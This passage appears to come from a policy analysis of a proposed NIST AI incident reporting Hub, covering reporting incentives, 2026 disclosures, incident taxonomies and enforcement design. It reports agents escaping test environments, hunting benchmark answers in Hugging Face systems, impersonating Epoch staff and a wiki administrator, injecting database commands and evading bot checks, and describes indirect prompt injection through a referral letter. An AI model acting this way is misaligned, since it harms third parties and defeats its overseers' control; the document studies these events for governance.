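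Hospitals provide better measurements, because researchers can compare staff reports with patients' medical records. In a 2011 study, David Classen and colleagues reviewed 795 records from three American hospitals and found 393 adverse events by all methods, only four of which had been reported voluntarily. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2012 that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, even to their own hospital's system. In 2025 the same office found that hospitals had not captured about half of such events in a later sample.

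In the 2012 study, the main reason staff did not report an event was that they did not think of it as something to report. Nurses and doctors saw a fall or a drug reaction as an ordinary complication and moved on, without weighing p against r. An AI engineer could easily do the same with an agent that tries a blocked website and gives up. Stronger confidentiality would not help, but the Hub could publish plain examples of the events it wants reported.

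The comparison with hospitals is loose. A developer would be reporting on itself to the government, usually with more at stake than a nurse reporting to an employer, so companies might report an even smaller share of the incidents they see than hospital staff do. However, a developer's software can flag odd behaviour automatically, and a busy ward has no close equivalent.

### The Frontier Model Forum

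Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The agreement between these six rivals to share information is the best evidence that AI companies will voluntarily give safety warnings to another organisation.

It is much harder to say how much members share. The slides from NIST's May workshop give examples, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, but omit how often members share them and which companies contribute. One member could be supplying most of the warnings while the others read them, and outsiders would not know.

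Members also have reasons to confide in each other that they would not have for confiding in the Hub. Each knows some of the others' weaknesses, so a member that leaked a rival's flaw would risk having its own flaws leaked. Members also train similar models, so they can use a warning at once. NIST has no models to protect, and it answers to elected officials who may want to see what it has received.

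The slides also warn against designing a sharing system that accidentally triggers a legal duty to report. If telling a fellow member about a jailbreak started a deadline for notifying a regulator, lawyers would want to read every message first, and engineers would probably send fewer. The Hub would have the same problem if a report to NIST counted as notice to another agency.

The Hub would be less useful to the largest developers because they already receive each other's warnings through the Forum. To attract them, NIST would have to offer information that the Forum can't, such as reports from hospitals and independent researchers, or what the government knows about the people attacking AI companies. Developers outside the Forum would have more to gain from joining the Hub.

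### What companies disclosed in 2026

Companies published many accounts of AI incidents in 2026, but the number is weak evidence of their willingness to report. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that an incident count depends on how often systems fail, how widely people use them and how readily anyone reports the failures. Self-driving cars are easier to study because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions. Researchers have no such benchmark for most other AI systems. A better way to judge willingness is to check, for each incident, whether anyone outside the company already had evidence of it.

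According to Elcomsoft, a digital forensics company, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had been inside part of its production systems, and that it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own. The agent had been running an internal benchmark with its refusals on cyber tasks switched off, and had gone looking for the answers. Hugging Face had already gone public and was trying to find out who was responsible, so OpenAI's admission is weak evidence of whether it would have disclosed the incident if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

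The day before, OpenAI had published another report, about an internal model that misbehaved while OpenAI staff were using it. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* calls both reports unusually candid. Few outsiders could have known about the internal case, so it is the best candidate for an unforced disclosure. But OpenAI may already have expected hard questions about its agents that week, and publishing an account of its own choosing would have been a sensible way to prepare.

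An incident on an old German-language wiki suggests that organisations may not report voluntarily. OpenAI's agents had taken the wiki over as a message board for working on tasks together, and from late May some of them posed as its administrator. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public in September. The evidence was on a public website, so if Moody is right, OpenAI either thought nobody would look or did not think the incident worth announcing. About a week after Moody's article, Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reported that the company had published a reporting framework and disclosed six more incidents. The framework may show a change of policy, but it came after a summer of bad publicity.

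When several organisations know about the same fault, they may also wait for each other before reporting it. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for developers, had set up a test environment wrongly. One customer disclosed the problem on 30 July. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that it held back its own report until all the relevant customers had commented, out of respect for their processes. This was courteous, but other evaluators with the same mistake in their set-ups could have used the details earlier. A confidential report to the Hub could have warned them without Irregular having to publish before its customers had commented.

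Companies also differed greatly in how much they disclosed. OpenAI published a summary of what went wrong at two of its outside evaluators, including Irregular, and the steps taken in response. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Meta confirmed a similar case in which its Muse Spark 1.1 model got online through an evaluator's mistake and exploited a weakness at another company. Meta did not name that company or release a full report. The question for the Hub is therefore both whether a company will report and how much it will disclose.

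The most interesting case is the paired accounts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates models. In October, Trajectory gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents went to Epoch's live website to look for benchmark answers that did not exist. They searched for hidden parts of the site, tried to inject commands into its database and posed as real Epoch employees, giving their names and positions. Trajectory then pointed the agents at a local copy, but they recognised it as a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back there twice.

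Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three such events and states that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch and Trajectory published their accounts on the same day, and no regulator had required either to do so. Epoch also proposed that evaluators get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

Neely attributes both organisations' good behaviour to "the certainty that the other party would publish", which corresponds to a very high p in the formula. If the developer in the earlier example put the chance of exposure at 95%, hiding the serious incident would cost it $9.5 million on average, and it would report even with weak confidentiality. However, Neely is inferring the motive, and accepts that both organisations also had reputations to protect.

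Epoch's account is weak evidence that organisations will admit their own failures, because Epoch was the victim and had little to be embarrassed about. Trajectory's account is better evidence because it described a gap in the firm's own oversight while a manager was on medical leave, which Epoch could hardly have found in its server logs. Epoch could have shown that agents attacked its site, so fear of exposure may explain why Trajectory published an account at all, but it doesn't fully explain why Trajectory included the oversight gap. Trajectory sells evaluations and may simply have decided that a thorough account was good for business, but it was still more candid than it had to be.

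The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also disclosed an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. A public body has less to fear from investors and competitors than a company does, so its disclosure is weak evidence of how companies would behave.

Outsiders are becoming more likely to discover incidents involving agents that act on the public internet. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects traces that such agents have left. In one October entry, agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get round bot checks during benchmark runs. In another, the investigator could identify neither the model nor its operator, so a visible trace may not lead back to a company.

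### Access for contributors only

CISA's programme had many readers and few contributors. The contributors' tier that Croxton and colleagues proposed would discourage organisations from reading without contributing. Robusto left the tier out of the later memo and relied instead on confidentiality and NIST's good relations with industry to encourage reporting.

The 2024 memo would let companies earn access to the tier with trivial reports. If most did, access would stop being much of a reward. Staff could grant a year's access for each report they found useful, but companies would then argue about what "useful" meant, and some would exaggerate.

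Contributor-only access also shuts out people who need the data but have little or nothing to contribute. A small clinic that uses an AI scribe may never have noticed an error, but would benefit more than most from reading about errors that others have found. A start-up that builds on another company's model sees only the outputs and can't say much about causes. Academics who study AI failures may not run any AI systems themselves. These groups could find patterns that the developers missed, or at least check NIST's interpretation of them.

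The reward can even discourage reporting, because every extra reader might recognise the company. Suppose that, in the serious incident above, fuller access raises the benefit of reporting from $200,000 to $500,000, but wider circulation raises the chance of someone using the report against the company from 2% to 5%. The net cost of reporting then rises from $300,000 to $600,000. Under these figures, the extra access is worth having only if the wider circulation adds less than 1.5 percentage points to that chance.

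The standards body would do better to give urgent warnings to everyone who can act on them, and to let researchers apply for access whether or not they have contributed. Withholding a warning from a hospital because it had filed no reports would be hard to defend if a patient were then hurt. Contributors could get rewards that nobody else needs, such as a call with the analyst who studied their report or a private comparison with their peers. A developer might learn that it takes 60 days to notice an escaped agent when the average is nine. The comparison would need several contributors, because with two, each could work out the other's figure from the average.

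### Would companies hide what matters most?

Voluntary reporting seems least likely to work where the Hub would be most valuable, such as when a developer finds in a test that an unreleased model gives expert help with a pathogen. Nobody outside the company knows, so p is tiny, and a report could delay a profitable launch, so L is very large. The formula therefore predicts that the developer won't report. Careful companies might report anyway, but if their reports became known, they would look more dangerous than careless rivals that had kept quiet. The Institute for Law & AI argues for mandatory reporting partly because companies know much more than the government about the technology and may be reluctant to disclose serious events.

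The Hub does not need a report from every company, because one report of a shared fault is enough to warn the others. Suppose ten developers encounter the same fault and each independently has a 14% chance of reporting it, which is the share of events that hospital staff reported in the 2012 study. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. With five developers, it is 53%.

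This calculation assumes that the companies decide independently. But their lawyers read the same court decisions and may all give the same advice, which would bring the chance down towards 14%. The reply also fails for a dangerous capability that only the leading developer has reached, since no other company could report it. It works quite well for the failures of summer 2026, when several companies' agents got out of badly configured test environments. One early report could have prompted the other companies to check their own environments.

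Making reports mandatory would not by itself reveal a secret test result. A fine would increase what a company loses if the result is exposed, but would not make exposure more likely. If the chance of exposure is 1%, a $1 million fine adds only $10,000 to the expected cost of hiding the result. Raising that chance requires someone who can see inside the company, such as an auditor or an employee.

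The Hub's channel for employees could therefore also make companies more willing to report. If six engineers saw the test and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, the government would have about a 26% chance of finding out. Using the other figures for the serious incident, the developer would stay silent if the chance of exposure were 1%, even with strong confidentiality. At 26%, hiding the incident would cost it about $2.6 million on average, well above the $300,000 net cost of reporting with strong confidentiality. With weak confidentiality, reporting would cost $3.9 million, so the developer would still stay silent.

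## From reports to taxonomies and standards

If NIST turned the lessons of many reports into guidance, developers that had never filed or read a report could use those lessons too. Hub staff would first code each report by cause, system, harm and severity, and check that two people coded it the same way. They would then group similar reports, look for a recurring failure and test a remedy. NIST could draft guidance from the results, invite public comment and encourage companies to adopt the final version.

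### One incident in six taxonomies

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends that US policymakers develop a classification system for AI incidents. They could build on existing work. The AI Incident Database hosts four taxonomies, which Sidhu and colleagues divide into those that classify an incident's cause and those that classify its harm. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, and NIST has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

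The table shows one reasonable way to classify an incident from the AI Incident Database under each taxonomy. In the incident, an AI scribe falsely recorded drug use in a patient's record. The last column covers an invented variation in which somebody hides an instruction in the patient's referral letter, and the scribe adds the same false claim as a result.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | The scribe's error | The hidden instruction |
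|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause, each marked "known" or "potential" | Transcription; speech recognition and a language model (potential); invented content (potential) | The same purpose and technology; confusing a document's text with a command (known) |
| CSET's harm framework | Tangible or intangible harm, and whether it has happened yet | Intangible harm has happened, and tangible harm may follow if a doctor relies on the record | The same |
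| MIT's causal taxonomy | Who or what caused it, whether on purpose, and when | AI, unintentional, after release | Human, intentional, after release |
| MIT's domain taxonomy | Seven areas of risk with 24 subdivisions | AI failures and limitations, or misinformation | Malicious use, or security |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | No entry | Indirect prompt injection |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | The type of model, the stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge | No entry | Indirect prompt injection by someone who controls a document but not the model |

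The patient suffers the same harm in both cases, so CSET's framework groups them together, while MIT's causal taxonomy separates them. The Hub would need both groupings because the first helps staff see how often false medical records hurt patients, and the second helps them choose a remedy. A doctor who checked the notes might catch either error, but making the scribe ignore commands in documents would help only against the attack.

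MITRE's and NIST's taxonomies have no category for the original error because nobody attacked the scribe. If the Hub used only those two, it could not classify accidents or biased screening scores, and it would have no obvious category for an agent that attacks somebody else.

Merging the six taxonomies into one seems unnecessary. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions, whereas conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction because legal duties depend on them. The Hub could apply MIT's causal taxonomy to every report, since it requires only three quick choices, and add CSET's categories for harm. Staff could record a technical cause when they knew one and use the attack taxonomies only for attacks. They would still need a separate severity scale.

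Analysts also need to know which system was involved. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) suggests linking incident reports to government-run registries that list each AI system's purpose, inputs, outputs, techniques and responsible organisations. An analyst could then check whether a scribe's errors began after an update or retraining.

Any taxonomy that sorts incidents by technology will become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that one designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Changing the categories fixes this but makes old and new figures hard to compare. The Hub should therefore keep a de-identified account of each event alongside its codes, so that staff can recode old reports when the categories change.

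### Checking that coders agree

Two careful people can file the same incident differently. One might put the scribe's error under misinformation and the other under AI failures. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two analysts sort 100 reports into malfunction and misuse. Each labels 90 as malfunction and 10 as misuse, and they agree on 90 reports, of which 85 are malfunction and only 5 are misuse. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 82% of reports on average, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is the analysts' improvement over chance (0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08) divided by the largest possible improvement (1 − 0.82 = 0.18), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no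 better than chance.

A low kappa often means the categories are unclear. Staff should then rewrite the definitions and code a fresh sample before they count anything. Otherwise, an apparent rise in misuse could be due only to a change of analyst.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, none of the four taxonomies in the AI Incident Database covers all of its incidents. Language models could classify incidents much faster than human coders. Abraham and colleagues worked with 1,200 incidents that a language-model tool had sorted under MIT's two taxonomies. But two copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so a high kappa between them would be weak evidence that their labels were correct. Hub staff could use such a tool if they regularly compared its labels with those of human coders on a random sample.

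### From a group of reports to guidance

Two cases from 2026 show why incidents are hard to group. In Anthropic's test, a practice copy of a visa form failed to load and the model went to the real one. In Trajectory Labs' test, agents worked out that a website was a copy and returned to the original. An analyst coding by outcome would group the two cases, because in both an agent left a copy for a live website, but an analyst coding by cause would separate them.

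The choice affects the remedy. A more reliable copy would have helped only Anthropic. Blocking the live site by name might not have stopped Trajectory's agents, which found the site's IP address. A strict list of permitted destinations, which the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends where possible, would probably have stopped the agents in both tests.

Two cases would be too few to justify a standard but enough to justify an experiment. NIST could break a practice form on purpose and watch what agents do. Suppose they go to a live site in 12 of 100 runs, but in only five of 100 when their instructions tell them to stop if a page fails to load. The instruction seems to help, but a gap this large would appear roughly one time in ten even if it did nothing. The same proportions over 1,000 runs per condition would be convincing. NIST would also have to check the remedy for side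 effects. A strict list of allowed destinations might prevent every visit to a live site but make some legitimate tests impossible.

NIST would then describe the failure, the remedy and the evidence in draft guidance, without naming the companies. In public comments, a small evaluator might explain that it can't afford the remedy, or an engineer might point out a way around it. Comments come mostly from organisations that can spare someone to write them, so NIST would probably hear more from developers than from patients or tenants. The original reports would partly correct for this if members of the public had sent some of them.

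Companies could ignore the final version. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) shows that even those that wanted to follow it would need more than a document. Its five layers are laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. For this failure, a standard might require a test environment to contain an agent when a page is missing. An assessment procedure would specify how to remove the page and how many runs to make, software could automate the runs, and an auditor could certify the result. Without an agreed procedure, each company would choose its own test and might well choose an easy one.

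### What voluntary counts can't show

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in one year and people report 5% of them. The next year, the number of incidents falls but people become more willing to report.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% | Doubled |
| Reports | 50 | 90 | +80% |

Hub staff would see only the 50 and the 90, and could easily conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous. If people also used AI twice as much in the second year, incidents per use would have fallen by 55%.

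For the same reason, nobody should use the reports to rank companies. A ranking would make developers who report candidly look worse than careless ones, and it would give every developer a reason to report less.

Staff could try to estimate the total by comparing two sources, as epidemiologists do for diseases that doctors often miss. Suppose journalists independently cover 50 of the 900 incidents, and five of those also appear among the Hub's 90 reports. The estimate is 90 × 50 ÷ 5 = 900, which is correct. But spectacular incidents are more likely to be both covered by journalists and reported to the Hub. If that raised the overlap to 15, the estimate would fall to 300. The method also can't count incidents that had no chance of appearing in either source, such as a test result that only three employees know about.

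A single well-documented report can still prove that a new type of failure is possible, however many similar cases go unreported. A detailed report can also reveal the chain of causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan that traces an agent's failure through three kinds of factor: the system itself, such as its training data; the context, such as the tools it could use; and errors such as misinterpreting a request. In the visa case, the context included a broken practice form and access to the live internet. Removing either would probably have prevented the applications, and an analyst could work that out from one report.

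### Methods from public health

Health agencies have long worked with incomplete data, because many sick people never see a doctor. Abraham and colleagues adapted these agencies' methods to AI. Instead of estimating an exact risk, they place each type of harm in one of six phases:

1. No evidence that it has occurred
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, without effective controls
4. Endemic, meaning persistently common, and unmitigated
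5. Endemic but mitigated
6. Rare because controls are working

Before assigning a phase, they correct the figures for late reports, adjust for how much people use the technology, and try to remove the effect of media attention.

Abraham and colleagues first tried this on self-driving cars, because California's compulsory collision reports provide a check. The AI Incident Database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. The researchers then assigned phases from each source separately. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06). So even after statistical processing, the database, which relied mostly on news stories, revealed almost nothing about the trend in collisions.

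They propose having experts interpret the data. By reading the individual reports, they worked out when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise left, which identified two of the most important shifts in risk. The result is encouraging, but the test was not blind, because they also had the state's figures. A panel that had seen only the news reports would provide better evidence.

The second trial, on deepfakes, had no official figures to check against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents and used the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to estimate use of the technology. By this measure, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, although the number of incidents didn't surge until 2023. The pattern held when they varied their assumptions. Popularity on GitHub is a weak measure of use, though, because it reflects programmers'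 interest in a tool rather than how many fakes people make with it.

The six-phase rules classified deepfakes as endemic and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues also used judgement here, and called deepfakes unmitigated because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. This may well be right, but the choice matters because a government that read "mitigated" would probably do less about the problem.

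A Hub that announced phases would have to be careful, because people take such labels seriously. When a blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model", the Guardian reported the claim four days later as the finding of a "study". A statement from NIST would have more authority than a blog post, so NIST should publish the experts' reasoning and any dissent with each label.

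### Software weaknesses and the World Trade Center

In software security, reports of individual flaws led to a list of the mistakes that cause them. In 1999 MITRE launched the CVE list, in which each entry identifies one flaw in one product. In 2005 MITRE analysts sorted more than 1,400 of those flaws into about 290 types. These types became a basis for the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), first published in 2006, in which each entry describes a type of mistake that programmers make in many products.

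In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the software runs it. The CWE entry describes the mistake and how to avoid it, mainly by keeping commands separate from data. Companies that sell code-checking tools use the CWE's numbers, so programmers can find the same mistake under the same name before they release a product.

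The list has been more successful at giving people a common language than at eliminating the mistakes. SQL injection still ranked third in MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, even though the remedy was more than 20 years old. The CWE now also covers some AI failures. One entry added in 2024 describes software that lets a language model confuse outside text with its developer's instructions, which would fit the referral letter. A programmer can usually point to the line of code that causes an SQL injection, but Turri notes that the cause of an AI failure is hard to work out from observable behaviour, so many entries in an AI list would describe symptoms rather than causes.

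Between 2002 and 2005, the NIST team investigating the World Trade Center collapse examined steel from the towers and thousands of photographs and videos, and interviewed more than 1,000 people. NIST then made 30 recommendations. It had no power to change building codes, so supporters of the recommendations took proposals to the International Code Council, a private body that writes model codes for states and cities to adopt.

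In response, the council approved 23 changes to its codes in 2008. They included an extra staircase in buildings taller than 420 feet, glowing markings along exit routes and fireproofing that sticks more firmly to steel. Taller new buildings also needed a lift that firefighters could use. So NIST has influenced binding rules without being a regulator, and the Hub's supporters hope it could do the same for AI.

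The comparison is limited because the Hub would mostly receive reports of events that nobody else had noticed, whereas everyone knew that the towers had fallen. The Hub also could not compel anyone to explain those events, while the law governing NIST's building investigations lets NIST enter sites and issue subpoenas. If Congress created an independent investigative board for AI, as CSET has also suggested, the Hub's reports could help the board choose which incidents to investigate.

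### What NIST is drafting

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 and published the resulting report, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November. The report collects participants' views on current practice and the gaps in it. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to cybersecurity incidents, and may create new resources for model developers. It also wants to clarify which tasks fall to developers, to the organisations that deploy their models and to users.

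At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two separate projects. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI. The other would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. Discriminatory tenant-screening scores would probably not be a priority for either project.

The taxonomy of attacks is further along. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft that focuses on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. NIST wrote it after reviewing the research literature, talking to experts and doing its own studies.

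On 9 December, NIST (2026) also released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to its AI Risk Management Framework. The original, from January 2023, is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. It advises organisations to track and document their own incidents, but they have no duty to send those records to NIST.

This work has no national collection of AI incident reports to draw on. Incidents do influence NIST, since the October guidance followed the summer's escapes from test environments. But NIST has to learn about them from company announcements, journalists, researchers and attendees at its workshops. If a developer fixes a new kind of failure and tells nobody, NIST can't include it in a taxonomy.

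The Hub would add unpublished cases, which staff could use to check a draft before NIST finalised it. They might sort 200 recent reports into the proposed categories and count how many end up under "other". If 80 did, the categories would need more work, even if they fitted the literature well.

### Standards take years and models change in months

According to NIST's *Incident Response* page, NIST released the public draft of the current edition of SP 800-61 on 3 April 2024 and the final version exactly a year later. The previous edition dated from 2012. If NIST needed a year to collect enough reports of a new failure and write a draft, and another year to finalize it, a report sent in January 2027 might not affect a final guide until 2029, when the model that failed would probably be obsolete.

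This is a strong objection to standards about the behaviour of particular models, but a weaker one to standards about good engineering. Programmers have benefited from the same advice on SQL injection for decades, even though the software around it has changed greatly. Limiting what an agent can access will probably remain sensible whichever company makes the agent.

NIST could also publish some results much sooner. The times in this table are rough estimates, except the one for interim guidance, which is based on what happened in 2026.

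| Output | Time after the first reports | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hours to days | Telling people who can stop a current problem | Staff may not have verified it |
| Test case | Weeks | Checking whether other models fail in the same way | Developers may train models to pass it |
| Interim guidance | About three months | Giving companies common practices | Leaves difficult questions open |
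| Standard | Two years or more | Contracts, audits and building on other standards | May describe an old problem |

Agencies can publish interim guidance quickly if they accept gaps. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA appeared three months after Hugging Face announced its break-in. The agencies saved time by linking many of the practices to controls already in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and said they expected new technical solutions to change the details. Because there was no common severity score, they advised each company to set its own. Companies may therefore rate similar incidents differently, which would make their records hard to combine.

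Test cases keep up with new models best, because evaluators can run the same test on each one. Staff could turn the visa report into a small test with a task, a form that fails to load and a harmless imitation of the real website. An evaluator would run it and record whether the agent stopped, asked for help or went to the imitation site. If a later model did worse, evaluators would know within days, without waiting for NIST to revise a standard.

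A published test becomes less useful once developers train their models on it or an agent can look up the answers. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was looking for benchmark answers. NIST would need to keep some tests private and regularly change the details of the others. It would have to restrict access to tests of weapons-related capabilities from the start, because the questions themselves could help someone build a weapon.

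## How reports could reach enforcement

NIST could write guidance without naming a company, but some of the reports it drew on would describe illegal conduct. Croxton and colleagues wanted to minimise retribution against organisations that came forward, yet they expected Hub staff to share incidents with CISA, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the last two take companies to court. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew could be as useful to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

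Congress could settle this in at least four ways.

| Design | What enforcers receive | Candour | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | Nothing | Highest | Enforcers depend on complaints, journalists and their own investigations |
| Statistics only | Counts and trends | High, unless only a few companies could be the source | Enforcers can choose which industries to examine |
| Referral with a use limit | The report, but not as evidence | Depends on how far the limit reaches | Enforcers must prove the case from other evidence |
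| Full referral with reduced penalties | The report, as evidence | Lowest, especially for serious violations | The company answers for the violation but pays less |

Without referral, the Hub could make a simple promise that reporters would understand. But staff might learn of a continuing violation that nobody else knew about. They could ask the company to stop. If it refused, they could only wait for somebody else to notice.

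Transport law offers a model for sharing only statistics. The U.S. Code section *Furnishing of information, data, or reports by Federal agencies* bars staff at the Bureau of Transportation Statistics from releasing certain data in a form that identifies who provided it, or using the data for a "nonstatistical purpose". Under a similar rule, the Hub could tell the FTC that reports about AI debt collectors had tripled, and the FTC could start its own inquiry. That might be enough in some industries, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators' existing powers may cover many of the risks that incident reports uncover. But Congress shouldn't copy the transport rule word for word. Warning a hospital about a faulty AI scribe is a nonstatistical purpose, so the rule would also block the Hub's alerts.

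### Barring the report or barring the case

The law behind CISA's mandatory cyber reporting contains a use limit. Under the U.S. Code, federal, state, local and tribal governments generally may not use information "obtained solely through reporting" to CISA as a basis for regulating or penalising a company. Because of the word "solely", an agency that learns the same facts from a customer can act on them. A bar on action would go much further, because it would protect the company from penalties for the incident whatever the source of the evidence.

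Suppose a tenant-screening company tells the Hub on 1 June that an update to its score has caused 400 applicants to be rejected because of their race. On 1 August, one of those applicants, who doesn't know about the report, complains to the state attorney general.

| What the attorney general wants to do | Bar on using the report | Bar on using the report or anything it leads to | Bar on action over the incident |
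|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the report in court | No | No | No |
| Demand records because the report mentioned them | Possibly | No | No |
| Demand records because of the complaint, and fine the company if they prove a violation | Yes | Yes | No |

The version in the middle column resembles a rule in criminal law. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed the government to compel a witness to testify if prosecutors used neither the testimony nor anything derived from it. Prosecutors must then show that their evidence came from an independent source, which is hard if they have read the testimony. Similarly, if staff sent the June report to the lawyers who later handled the August complaint, the company could argue that the report had guided every question they asked. An enforcement agency would therefore have to separate the people who read Hub reports from those who bring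 cases.

US states have tried protecting companies that audit their own pollution, both with a privilege for the audit documents and with immunity for violations that a company reports and corrects. By August 2001, 20 states had both, five had only a privilege and one had only immunity (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2004, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to withdraw regulatory authority from states that adopted them.

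The cyber reporting law has an exception that would fit AI badly. It lets agencies use a report to investigate or prosecute an offence arising out of the incident. In an ordinary breach, the company that reports is the victim. But when a developer's own agent breaks into another company, the developer may be both the reporter and the suspect. If Congress copied the exception unchanged, developers would lose protection in the cases that worry them most.

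### Exceptions and who applies them

Even if the Hub normally referred no reports to enforcers, it would need exceptions for crimes, imminent danger and deliberate concealment. The exception for crimes should cover only conduct that somebody knew was wrong. Otherwise a company's lawyers would have to rule out every possible offence before the company reported anything, and the Hub would lose its early warnings.

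Imminent danger is a good reason to share the facts immediately with whoever can stop the harm, but not to withdraw the company's protection from penalties. Otherwise, companies would have the most to lose by reporting the most urgent dangers.

A company should lose its protection if it hid an incident until exposure looked likely or reported only the harmless part. The cyber reporting law is more lenient. If CISA has reason to believe that a company failed to report an incident, it can ask the company about it, and the answer gets the same protection as a report made on time, so a company that has stayed silent too long can still disclose the incident. This may be too lenient for a voluntary Hub, since a company could wait to be asked before reporting.

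A small panel of lawyers from outside both NIST and the enforcement agencies could decide whether a report describes a crime, working at first from a version without the company's name. Hub staff shouldn't decide, because they have no expertise in criminal law and reporters would start to see them as prosecutors. Asking the Justice Department would mean showing it the report. When a report describes imminent danger, there is no time for a panel, so the Hub's duty officer should decide alone. A company that loses its protection because it concealed something should be able to ask a judge to review that decision.

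The EPA once had a central group for similar decisions. A guidance document archived in EPA (2021) describes a "Quick Response Team" that was meant to give fast, fair and nationally consistent recommendations on whether companies qualified for reduced penalties. The EPA's enforcement office chaired the team. That is reasonable for a regulator, but the same arrangement would undermine a Hub that promised to keep enforcers at a distance.

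### The EPA's audit policy

The team was applying the EPA's 1995 audit policy, which provides the best evidence on what happens when a regulator rewards self-reporting. Before that, several companies, including Coors, had received large fines after telling regulators about pollution violations they had found themselves.

An environmental fine usually has two parts. One reflects the gravity of the violation, and the other recovers what the company gained by breaking the law. Under the current terms, EPA waives the whole gravity part if a company meets nine conditions:

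- It found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system.
- The discovery did not come from monitoring that the law already required.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if the law required.
- It came forward before a regulator would probably have found the violation.
- It corrected the violation, usually within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
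- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or settlement.
- It cooperated.

A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery still gets a 75% reduction in the gravity part of the penalty. The EPA can collect the economic gain in either case. It also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that acts in good faith and meets the applicable conditions.

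Nearly 28,000 facilities voluntarily disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication. In fiscal 2025 the agency processed 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities (EPA, *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*). It also concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases that year (EPA, 2026), so self-disclosure has supplemented ordinary enforcement without replacing it.

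In those first 25 years, the EPA refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. One refusal followed a release that forced an evacuation, and another followed an employee's death. The low number could mean that the agency was lenient, or that companies with serious violations rarely applied.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's results support the second explanation. They compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17% of the others. The average fine before any reduction was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases. In one large case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities, most of them failures to tell the authorities about batteries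 containing sulphuric acid.

Part of the explanation may be the way the EPA calculates its discount. Suppose the full fine is F, the gravity part makes up a share x of it, and the chance that the EPA finds the violation by itself is p. A company that reports pays (1 − x) × F, and one that stays silent pays p × F on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper when:

**x > 1 − p**

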